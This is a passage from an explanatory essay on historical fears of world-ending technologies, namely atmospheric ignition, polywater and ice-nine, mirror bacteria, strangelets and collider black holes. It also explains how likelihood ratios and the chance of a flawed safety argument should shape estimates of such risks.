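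The United States had already exploded several atomic bombs by the time they wrote the 1946 report. The physicists had done calculations before the first test, but it is unclear how closely these resembled the 1946 version. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report in 1943 that they never published. Most of the scientists at the test seem to have thought the question was settled, and Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. But when the flash lasted longer than he expected, James Conant, one of the project's leaders, first thought that the atmosphere had caught fire, even though he knew his colleagues had ruled this out.

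In March 1946, Percy Bridgman worried that an underwater atomic test might start a fusion reaction in the sea. Bridgman was a Nobel laureate who worked on high pressures, and he admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He argued that even the best minds lack the imagination to foresee what happens in entirely new conditions, and that to an outsider the case for taking even a slight risk of such a disaster looked very weak. He was mainly afraid that the public would turn against science if it learned how flimsy the safety argument was. His worry about the sea was mistaken, but he was right that a calculation covers only the mechanisms somebody has thought of.

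The fear came back in 1975, when the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley wrote about it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and asked for new calculations on modern computers. Bethe and others replied scornfully. Four years later Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, published a more thorough analysis and found that a nuclear detonation could not spread through the Earth's air or oceans under any circumstances. They calculated that the oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb of 20 million megatons to set them off, which is 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded. These margins are more reassuring than a plain "no", because an error in the physics would have to be very large to matter.

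### Ice-nine and polywater

In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* (1963), ice-nine is a form of ice that melts at 45.8 degrees Celsius, so it is solid at room temperature. A scientist invents it after a general asks for a way to deal with mud. Liquid water that touches even a single crystal freezes into ice-nine and can then freeze more water. When a piece falls into the sea, the oceans turn solid.

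The idea may have come from a real chemist. Earth Magazine's *From science to science fiction* recounts a legend that Irving Langmuir of General Electric suggested to H. G. Wells, in about 1930, that he write a story about water that was solid at room temperature. Wells never used the idea, and Vonnegut heard about it when he went to work in the company's press office in 1947.

Crystals can spread as they do in the novel. In 1998 the HIV drug ritonavir unexpectedly crystallized in a new form that was more stable and dissolved less well. Traces of the new form seeded fresh batches, and for a time the manufacturer could not make the old form and had to withdraw its capsules. Water has about twenty known solid forms, including a real ice IX that exists only at high pressure and very low temperature, but none of them could freeze the sea on a warm day.

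For a few years some scientists thought they had found something like it. In the early 1960s Nikolai Fedyakin, a Soviet chemist in Kostroma, let water vapour condense in hair-thin glass tubes and noticed traces of a thick, oily liquid. Boris Deryagin, a far more eminent chemist in Moscow, took over the research and described it to Western scientists in 1966. According to Slate (2013), the liquid was 40 per cent denser than water, turned into a brownish glass at minus 40 degrees, and would not boil away however much the researchers heated it.

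In June 1969 Ellis Lippincott of the University of Maryland, Robert Stromberg of the National Bureau of Standards and their colleagues reported in *Science* that the liquid absorbed infrared light in a pattern that matched none of about 100,000 known substances. They proposed that its water molecules had linked into a honeycomb, and called the liquid polywater.

Deryagin had become convinced that this was the most stable form of water, according to Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020). If so, ordinary water that touched it should turn into it. In a letter to *Nature* that October, Frank Donahoe, a physicist at Wilkes College in Pennsylvania, called polywater potentially "the most dangerous material on earth" and wanted scientists to treat it as a deadly virus until someone had shown it was safe. He warned that once seeds of it got into the soil, it would be too late to do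 anything. He feared that the Earth would end up like Venus, which he believed had lost its water in the same way. Stromberg recalled getting letters from the public that accused him of "destroying the world."

*Nature* printed several replies. Many scientists, including Stromberg, answered that if polywater were more stable than water, it would have spread long ago from the countless narrow cracks in natural rock. The chemist Joel Hildebrand observed in 1970 that water and silica, the main ingredient of glass, had been in contact for millions of years. Richard Feynman argued, according to Atlas Obscura's *Polywater, the Soviet Scientific Secret That Made the World Gulp*, that if water gave off energy as it turned into polywater, some animal should have evolved to live by drinking water and excreting polywater. Lippincott himself thought the danger slight, according to *Time*. *Polywater*,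 a Canadian government review by Manning, Adams and colleagues (1972), classed Donahoe's letter as science fiction.

I think this is a little unfair to Donahoe, who reasoned correctly from what the discoverers claimed. His critics started from the same claims, that polywater was more stable than water and so easy to make that it formed in a glass tube overnight. They saw that if both were true, the world would have no liquid water, and concluded that at least one was false.

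The critics' argument depends on polywater being easy to make, and it would be much weaker against a crystal that rarely forms in nature. The stable form of ritonavir was absent for the drug's first two years on sale because nothing had started the first crystal, and nothing about the old form showed that it was vulnerable. Liquid oceans are therefore strong evidence against polywater but only weak evidence against ice-nine.

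### The contaminated samples

Denis Rousseau, then a young chemist, ended the affair by examining samples of polywater. By his account in *Case Studies in Pathological Science* (Rousseau, 1992), he and Sergio Porto first pointed a laser at some polywater, and it turned to black char, which water cannot do. At Bell Laboratories, he then found that his samples were up to 60 per cent sodium, with a good deal of chlorine and sulphate. Polywater's supporters agreed that his samples were contaminated but said that theirs were clean.

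Rousseau therefore needed a test that didn't depend on whose samples were purer. He made polywater from heavy water, in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen. Deuterium atoms are about twice as heavy, so their bonds vibrate more slowly and should absorb different frequencies of infrared light. But the spectrum was the same, so it did not come from water's hydrogen. Then, after a game of handball, he wrung the sweat from his T-shirt and measured its spectrum, which looked strikingly like polywater's. He published the comparison in January 1971, and nearly all research on polywater stopped.

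Some of the contamination came from glass rather than sweat. The Canadian group tried to make larger quantities of polywater with porous glass and concluded that the product was mostly silicic acid, or dissolved glass. Manning and colleagues point out that Lavoisier, too, had shown in about 1770 that an earlier "conversion" of water into earth had only produced a solution of glass. They also noticed that by 1965 Deryagin himself had reported similar oddities in acetone, which was a clue because acetone molecules cannot link up in the way that theories of polywater required. Deryagin held out until 1973, when, according to Physics Today, he accepted that impurities were the cause and reported that his group had found silicon or other contaminants in even the cleanest samples.

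This showed that polywater did not exist, so it could not spread. It left open whether some other form of water could do what ice-nine does, but nobody has needed to settle that, because nobody has proposed another candidate.

### Whether the novel caused the alarm

Donahoe wrote his letter six years after *Cat's Cradle* was published, and his fear closely resembles the novel's ice-nine, but none of the histories cited here traces it to Vonnegut. He had grounds for it without the novel, since the discoverers were claiming a more stable form of water and he thought he could see the result on Venus. According to Distillations, polywater did remind some journalists and members of the public of ice-nine. Atlas Obscura suggests that interest grew because so many people had recently read the book, but offers no evidence for this.

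Polywater certainly didn't inspire Vonnegut's novel, although The Skeptic's *Nothing but a Dirty Film?* says it did. Vonnegut published the book three years before Deryagin told the West about his discovery. The Skeptic's account is more believable when it says that the press would probably have lost interest in polywater without Donahoe's letter.

So the novel probably helped people picture the danger and helped the story spread, but there is no good evidence that it made any scientist think the danger more likely. It also helped the sceptics. Rousseau cites ice-nine as an argument against polywater, because Vonnegut had worked out what the idea implied and polywater's supporters had not. Anyone who had finished the book knew what a more stable form of water would do to the sea, and could see that it hadn't happened.

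### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two versions that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Louis Pasteur, who discovered in 1848 that molecules can be handed, also wondered about reversed life. In Arthur C. Clarke's early story "Technical Error", an accident reverses a man, who then risks starving because ordinary food no longer nourishes him.

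Biologists had good reason to want mirror-image molecules. The body's enzymes cannot easily break them down, so they might work as long-lasting drugs, and a mirror cell could perhaps manufacture them. Some people saw a danger early, and the journalist John Bohannon wrote about it in *Wired* in 2010, but work towards mirror cells continued. Clarke's story contains the obvious reassurance that an escaped mirror bacterium would find little it could eat.

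Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was one of the researchers who gave up work on mirror life. She did so after studying the risks in detail with other scientists. In December 2024 she and 37 others, including the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages.

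They argue that the body's immune defences depend mostly on the shape of molecules. Immune cells detect bacteria with receptors that fit particular molecules, and they prepare a fuller response by cutting up the invader's proteins. Mirror-image molecules would fit many of the receptors badly, and the enzymes that cut up proteins would fail on mirror-image ones. Animals were already known to respond weakly to isolated mirror-image proteins. Plants and other animals rely on the same general principle, so the authors feared lethal infections in many species at once.

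The ecological argument is similar. Viruses and tiny predators keep ordinary bacteria in check, but most of them could not infect or digest a mirror version. Some nutrients have no handedness, so the authors thought a mirror bacterium might find enough to live on. It would not need to grow faster than its ordinary relatives if almost nothing killed it.

Nielsen considers mirror bacteria a plausible candidate for a recipe for ruin. They don't meet his definition at present because making them is neither cheap nor easy. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life", published in *Science*, says that making one would take large investments and major technical advances, and is probably at least a decade away. It recommends that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary, but it does not recommend stopping research on mirror-image drugs.

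Much of the disagreement since then has been about where research should stop. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a complete mirror organism is a very distant prospect and that people should not confuse it with useful work on mirror-image molecules. Scientists met to discuss the problem at the Pasteur Institute in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September. They broadly supported not making a living mirror bacterium, but agreed much less about which earlier steps to restrict. A chemist who wants better drugs and a biosecurity specialist who wants a wide safety margin can agree about the danger and still want research to stop at different points.

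The underlying biology is also uncertain. Receptors that fit badly may still respond a little, and a bacterium that can survive on scarce food may not grow fast enough inside an animal to kill it. Researchers can test single mirror-image molecules safely, but a whole bacterium inside a living body might behave in ways those tests don't show. The *Science* paper gives a strong reason for caution, though it falls far short of measuring the risk.

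### What made the fears checkable

Teller, Donahoe and the mirror-life researchers each described how the disaster would happen, which gave other people a specific claim to test. Bethe could check whether burning air would lose energy faster than it gained it, and Rousseau could check whether polywater contained any unusual water. If Donahoe had written only that chemistry might one day produce something terrible, nobody could have tested his claim with an experiment.

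How good the answer was depended on the theory and evidence available. Physicists understood radiation and the repulsion between nuclei well enough to assume the worst about everything else and still get a safe result. The polywater chemists had a poor theory, but they had a sample, which can settle an argument even between people who agree on very little. Immunology has no equation that gives biologists a safety factor for mirror bacteria, and the most direct experiment would require making the organism they fear. They have to rely on indirect evidence, so their disagreement could last a long time.

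These cases, like Clarke's mistaken experts, are not a random sample, so they don't show that two out of three such fears are false. Specialists checked them because the fears were precise and somebody had a strong reason to care. Vaguer fears, and those of people without the training or standing to be taken seriously, mostly never get checked. Published checks may also over-represent reassuring results. If Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had found a practical way to burn the atmosphere, their report would probably still be secret.

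## How much weight an intuition or a story deserves

Although specialists can check a particular fear, nobody can check every possible recipe for ruin, so anyone judging whether one exists has to decide how far to trust a feeling, a novel or other people's opinions. Probability theory has a simple tool for this, the *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable a piece of evidence would be if a claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false.

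To use it, turn the starting probability into odds and multiply:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Evidence with a ratio of 1 is useless, however striking it is, because it was just as likely to turn up either way.

### A novel and a tested mechanism

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a recipe for ruin is possible, or odds of 1 to 19, and then reads a gripping novel about one. Suppose also that somebody would write such a novel in 90 per cent of the worlds where a recipe is possible, and in 85 per cent of the worlds where none is. Multiplying her odds by 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, gives 1.06 to 19, which raises her probability to 5.3 per cent.

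The novel should hardly change her view, because a novelist needs a device that readers will accept, whether or not nature allows it. The story fits a world with a recipe for ruin very well, but it fits a world without one nearly as well, which is easy to miss if she considers only the first.

Suppose a chemist proposes a definite mechanism, and other experts try hard to refute it and fail. If this is ten times as likely where a recipe is possible as where it is not, her odds become 10 to 19, a probability of 34 per cent. She should make this large change even if the chemist's account is dull.

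A real test must also be able to count against the fear. Suppose the ratio of 10 came from a 30 per cent chance that a mechanism would survive expert scrutiny if recipes for ruin exist, and a 3 per cent chance if they don't. Experts would then refute the mechanism 70 per cent of the time in the first case and 97 per cent in the second, a ratio of 0.72. If they do refute it, she should lower her estimate from 5 per cent to 3.7 per cent. One refuted scare is therefore weak evidence that there are no recipes.

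The same calculation works for intuitions. If 60 per cent of thoughtful people would feel that a recipe was possible in a world that had one, and 50 per cent would feel that way in a world that didn't, a gut feeling of "yes" should raise an estimate of 5 per cent to 5.9 per cent. A gut feeling of "no" should lower it to 4 per cent. Nobody knows the true percentages, but there is little reason to think they are far apart, since nobody has had the practice and feedback that make expert intuition trustworthy.

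As with the locksmith and the safe, failing to think of a recipe is evidence against one only if the person trying might have succeeded. If a team of specialists had a 50 per cent chance of finding a recipe if one existed, their failure should lower the reader's probability that one exists to 2.6 per cent.

All these figures are invented, including the 5 per cent. The method tells people how far to move, not where to start.

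### Ten believers

Suppose the reader meets ten intelligent people who think a recipe is possible, and she judges each opinion to be twice as likely if a recipe is possible as if it isn't. If the ten reached their views independently, each opinion doubles her odds. Ten doublings turn odds of 1 to 19 into 1,024 to 19, a probability of about 98 per cent.

If all ten got the idea from one novel and added nothing to it, their opinions count as one, with a ratio of at most 2. Her odds are then at most 2 to 19, a probability of about 9.5 per cent. Whether she ends up nearly certain or mildly suspicious depends entirely on where the ten people got their belief, which she can find out by asking them.

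Real cases mostly fall in between. The imaginative scientists who worry Nielsen have different specialities and have probably thought about different parts of nature. But if most of them give fire and the fission chain reaction as their reasons, they are repeating one argument, and the tenth physicist to mention fission adds very little to what the first said. Likewise, ten economists who dismiss recipes for ruin because past predictions of doom failed are all relying on the same failed predictions.

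### When a story does count

A story can teach a reader something if it describes a mechanism she had not considered. Many people assume that destroying the world would take an enormous amount of energy, so a teenager couldn't do it. *Cat's Cradle* shows the flaw in that argument, because in the novel a tiny crystal of ice-nine is enough to freeze the sea. A reader who had relied on the energy argument should become less confident that recipes for ruin are impossible, even if she is sure that ice-nine doesn't exist. A lecture that explained the same idea would have done just as well.

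She should be careful about how much to add to her estimate. If 4 points of her 5 per cent were already for mechanisms nobody had told her about, a newly described one should come partly out of those 4. Otherwise her estimate would rise with every new thriller she read, until she was terrified.

### The argument from survival

The Earth has existed for about 4.5 billion years, and nothing has frozen its oceans or turned it into a black hole. According to the *argument from survival*, such catastrophes must therefore be impossible or at least very rare. Nielsen agrees that if ice-nine could form easily by chance, it would have formed by now, so it is unlikely to do so in the next thousand years. But he thinks this is very weak evidence about whether somebody could design it, because random processes produce only a tiny part of what is possible with matter, while a person who understands water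 can search for the dangerous arrangements.

A rough count shows what he means. The oceans contain about 5 × 10<sup>46</sup> water molecules. If each had formed a new arrangement with its neighbours a trillion times a second for four billion years, they would have formed about 10<sup>76</sup> arrangements. A seed of 100 molecules, each of which could sit in ten ways, has 10<sup>100</sup> possible arrangements, so about one in 10<sup>24</sup> of them would have occurred.

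The best reply is that ordinary ice would also fail this test, yet ponds freeze every winter. Molecules tend to settle into stable arrangements, and a crystal can grow a few molecules at a time, so a stable form appears far sooner than the number of possible arrangements suggests. Evolution also does better than chance, because it keeps what works.

Nielsen's point therefore applies best to things that nature can't reach by small steps, such as a mirror bacterium. An ordinary bacterium would have to reverse nearly all its molecules at once to become one, because a half-reversed cell would not work. So the absence of mirror bacteria in nature is only weak evidence that chemists couldn't build one. The absence of an ordinary germ that kills everyone is better evidence that such a germ can't be made, because evolution has had many chances to produce it.

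A second difficulty is that no species can look back and find that it has died out. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) uses the example of vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Even if it wiped out a typical region of the universe every 10,000 years, anyone alive to think about it would be living somewhere it had not reached.

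*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model to show how this distorts the record, with a supervolcanic eruption as the catastrophe. Suppose, to put numbers to it, that an eruption had a 50 per cent chance of happening in some past period, and that people had only a 10 per cent chance of existing today if it did. The chance that people who do exist will find traces of the eruption is then

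(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

They would think such eruptions much rarer than they are. If nobody could survive one, the record would never show any, whatever the true rate.

### Looking where we would have survived

Tegmark and Bostrom's own answer was to look at places whose destruction people would have survived. Every planet from Mercury to Neptune still pulls on its neighbours as a normal planet should, so none has collapsed in 4.6 billion years. Astronomers also see many stars more than 10 billion years old. If natural events often turned planets or stars into something else, these planets and stars would be gone.

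This test can't detect vacuum decay, because the destruction would arrive at the same moment as the light from it. They instead used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They argued that if such catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier, before their region was hit. They calculated that the Earth's late formation rules out a rate above roughly one per billion years, with 99.9 per cent confidence.

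The physicist Adrian Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the date does not show this for most of the catastrophes on their list. If disasters strike planets at a steady rate, an early planet and a late one have the same chance of lasting long enough to produce observers. The calculation works only if a catastrophe also prevents planets from forming later in the same place. A stray black hole would not do this, because it would have moved on long before a later planet formed. Vacuum decay looks like an exception, since no ordinary planet could form in a region it had destroyed, and that is the case for which Tegmark and Bostrom needed the argument.

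Even if their number is right, it is little reason to feel safe from recipes for ruin. They say it doesn't generally cover disasters that need technology, such as engineered microorganisms, and the age of Neptune isn't evidence about what a chemist might make next year.

Smaller disasters may be more useful evidence. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recommends testing an estimate of a great disaster against the smaller, more common ones that it also predicts. If there were many cheap ways to kill everybody, there would probably be even more cheap ways to destroy one city, and survivors could report them. Fire has destroyed many cities, but centuries of tinkering have produced little else that could do so and that a teenager could afford, which is mildly reassuring. The test works less well for anything that spreads without limit, such as ice-nine, because it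 has no smaller version that would destroy only one city.

### Strangelets and the Moon

Particle colliders are the best test of these arguments, because physicists have cited survival in defending colliders for more than twenty years and critics have examined the details. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. The physicist Frank Wilczek published a comment on fears about the machine. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he added, apparently as an afterthought, that RHIC making strangelets was "a speculative but quite respectable possibility". He also wrote that a disaster was not plausible, but the press published more and more worried stories.

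Ordinary nuclei consist of two types of quark, called up and down. A strangelet would also contain a third type, the strange quark, and some theorists thought it might be more stable than ordinary matter. A negatively charged strangelet would attract a nucleus and absorb it, which would make the strangelet positive. It would then take in electrons until it was negative again, and absorb another nucleus. This could continue until it had converted the whole Earth.

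Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, found no absolute barrier to this growth if such an object existed. But four things would all have to be true first:

- strange matter is stable without enormous pressure on it;
- even very small lumps of it last long enough to do harm;
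- its most stable form has a negative charge;
- a collision can make such a lump.

They thought each of these unlikely, especially the last. Collisions are very hot and strangelets would be cold, so making one would be like producing an ice cube in a furnace. One deliberately generous estimate was that a dangerous strangelet would appear once in 10<sup>46</sup> collisions, and RHIC was due to make about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup>.

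They also used the Moon as evidence. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei that have been hitting the iron in the Moon's surface for billions of years. The collisions most like RHIC's, in which nuclei about as heavy as gold strike iron at equivalent energies, have happened there some 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> times, a million times RHIC's planned total, and the Moon is still rock.

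But a cosmic ray hits a stationary Moon, so anything it creates keeps moving fast and might break up before it stops. Two beams meeting head-on in a collider can leave something almost at rest. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into newly forming stars and eventually make them explode, and astronomers don't see enough exploding stars for that to be common. Other physicists then pointed out that a strangelet might decay before it reached a star and still last long enough to cause a disaster at Brookhaven.

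Each repair left a narrower gap. Jaffe and colleagues thought the remaining gaps depended on far-fetched assumptions, and they based their case on theory instead. A gap in the Moon argument doesn't make strangelets easier to produce. Kent (2000) made the same distinction in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, listing possible flaws in the evidence from space that didn't affect the theoretical arguments.

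In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) objected mainly to how large a risk people were willing to call safe. Dar and his colleagues had put the chance of catastrophe below 2 in 100 million over RHIC's ten years. Kent multiplied this by the world's population and got up to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious bound based on the Moon, 1 in 100,000, allowed up to 60,000. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues had said that an even weaker bound, about 1 in 10,000, left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew such remarks after Kent objected, but he found that Brookhaven's website still linked to the old version in April 2003.

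Kent stressed that these figures are upper bounds, not estimates. Under the most cautious assumptions, the Moon's survival doesn't rule out a risk of 1 in 100,000, but that doesn't show the risk is that high.

### Black holes and dead stars

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva prompted a different fear, that its collisions might create microscopic black holes. Some theories allow this by giving space extra dimensions and making gravity very strong at tiny distances. Physicists expect any such black holes to lose energy through Hawking radiation and evaporate almost instantly. But nobody had observed this radiation, so critics asked what would happen if this prediction was wrong.

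Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) also began with cosmic rays in CERN's own *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*. They calculated that more than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy have struck the Earth since it formed. That is about a hundred thousand times the number of collisions the LHC's two main detectors were expected to record in their working lives.

Speed was again a problem, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving extremely fast. The Earth would stop it if it had an electric charge, but a neutral one could pass straight through harmlessly, while a slow one from the LHC might stay.

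Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, studied white dwarfs and neutron stars, the compressed remains of dead stars, because they are dense enough to stop even the fast, neutral black holes that cosmic rays would make. They supposed that black holes don't evaporate and don't keep a charge, although they considered both very unlikely. How fast such a black hole grows then depends on the distance at which the extra dimensions stop strengthening gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the Sun will die before a black hole inside the Earth could consume it. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have consumed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old.

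Together the two results cover every distance, and both apply from 1.5 to 20 nanometres. Giddings and Mangano also assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars, so their errors should mostly overstate the danger. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) later applied a similar analysis to a proposed collider about seven times as powerful.

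This is a much better argument than "the Earth is still here", because it doesn't depend on our own survival and it accounts for the difference in speed. But the CERN review isn't an independent second opinion. Its section on stable black holes relies on Giddings and Mangano's calculations, Mangano co-wrote both papers, and four of the review's five authors worked in CERN's theory division. That doesn't make them wrong, but if one paper has a mistake, the other probably has it too.

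### The chance that the argument is wrong

Neither paper gave a probability of disaster, but Mangano mentioned figures below 10<sup>-40</sup> in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). It's hard to be that sure of anything. A physicist who checks a long calculation and finds no mistake has not shown that the chance of a mistake is anywhere near as low as one in 10<sup>40</sup>.

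Ord and colleagues turned this thought into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The first term is the risk if the argument is right. The second is the risk that comes from the possibility that it's wrong, which the argument can't include.

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Multiplying those last two chances gives one in a million, so the total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

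A one in a thousand chance that the report is wrong may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers were scrutinised as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses are wrong, even though everyone is trying to get them right. Dar and colleagues' paper on strangelets had about 30 steps. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3 per cent chance of failing, far more than the risk it was meant to limit.

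They sort the possible mistakes into three kinds. A calculation can be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. A model can leave something out, as the designers of Castle Bravo did. Or the underlying theory can be inadequate. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but he couldn't have allowed for radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet.

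If an estimate of one in a billion is mistaken, the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. For middling estimates, a mistake could as easily go either way. A second argument helps if it fails for different reasons from the first. The LHC safety case is strong in this way, because dangerous black holes would have to survive Hawking radiation, lose their charge and also somehow leave white dwarfs intact.

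For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 per cent, which they thought nobody had shown.

This last number is the weak point of their analysis. A flaw in a safety argument only takes us back to where we were before anyone made the argument. Brookhaven had run RHIC for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety case neglected observer selection, and the flaw harmed nobody. Someone who thought stable, neutral, fast-growing black holes extremely unlikely to begin with could put the figure far below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues would want reasons for that, which is fair, but they had no evidence for a high figure either.

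The years of safe running since then are only weak evidence that there was no risk. If the risk was one in a million, a safe run was still 99.9999 per cent likely, so the likelihood ratio between that risk and no risk is almost exactly 1.

The formula implies that an intuition can't justify a probability very close to 0 or 1. Suppose somebody feels that the chance of a recipe for ruin is one in a million, but intuitions about such remote questions fail one time in ten, and when they fail the chance is 5 per cent. The total is then about 0.5 per cent, 5,000 times the original estimate. By the same calculation, somebody who starts at 99 per cent would come down to about 90 per cent.

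### Objections to using numbers at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. They accept probabilities based on many past cases, such as an insurer's, or on a tested model, such as an astronomer's forecast of an asteroid's path. Human extinction by AI has no past cases and no tested model, so in their view an estimate of its probability is only the forecaster's feeling expressed as a number. A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions doesn't help much, because nobody can measure how accurate forecasts of unique or extremely rare events are.

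All of this applies to recipes for ruin. For example, Kent reports that in an interview published in 1959, Arthur Compton said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of destroying the world had been more than three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. No such calculation is known. The figure had sounded like physics for forty years when Kent asked Hans Bethe about it. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and said it was far too large.

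In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticises writers who answer a challenge to a startling claim by saying that it surely deserves at least a 1 per cent chance. With the future of humanity at stake, 1 per cent is enough to win the argument, although nobody has offered new evidence. Thorstad thinks an implausible claim needs extensive argument before it gets even a small probability. He has also complained that when researchers look closely at a well-defined existential risk and find it small, people tend to shift their concern to a vaguer one that is harder to examine.

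That complaint applies easily to a recipe for ruin, since refuting one candidate doesn't rule out "some recipe nobody has thought of". The complaint is a good reason to be less afraid after each refutation, but not to drop the fear entirely, because other mechanisms remain possible and people leave some of the details vague for safety.

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people still have to decide what to do. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those of the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Like the people who warn about AI, the engineers had no large statistical trials to cite, only a qualitative judgement that the shuttle might not be safe. NASA could not avoid the question by declining to estimate the risk, because launching was itself a decision. Doing nothing about a possible danger is also a choice,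 and anyone who makes it has in effect treated the probability as low.

However, a decision may not require a precise number. Suppose restricting some line of research would do a thousandth as much harm as the catastrophe. On a simple comparison of expected harm, the restriction is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. A committee then has to judge only whether the reduction exceeds that threshold, and needn't choose between 2 per cent and 7 per cent. If honest estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism still applies in full, and the committee would do better to look for measures that are worth having anyway, such as early detection of new diseases.

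Huge stakes could still be used to justify anything. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after an imaginary unarmed mugger who threatens harm so enormous that even a tiny chance he means it seems reason enough to pay. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny, but that reply doesn't work for recipes for ruin, where estimates start near zero.

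Ord and colleagues have a better answer, which is that a fear deserves extra weight only when there is some reason to think one choice is more dangerous than the other. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but no known mechanism connects the two, and it seems just as likely that *not* dropping it would, so the two fears cancel out. The fear of mirror bacteria does deserve extra weight, because biologists can explain why making them would be riskier than leaving them alone. The fear that science might turn up something terrible hardly does, since science might also turn up the defence.

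### Questions to ask of an intuition

Someone who wants to examine their answer to the oracle could work through these questions in order. The early ones need only a few minutes' thought and may make the later ones unnecessary.

1. What exactly am I saying is possible, with what means, and by when?
2. Where did I get this feeling, and would I have it anyway if the truth were the opposite? If I would, it should barely move me.
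3. How many of the people who agree with me reached their view separately?
4. Is there a definite mechanism, and has anyone competent tried to refute it? If I am relying on the world's survival, could chance have produced the thing already, and would anybody be here if it had?
5. If an argument reassures or frightens me, how likely is it to contain a mistake, and what would I believe without it?
6. What would I do differently if the probability were ten times higher or ten times lower?
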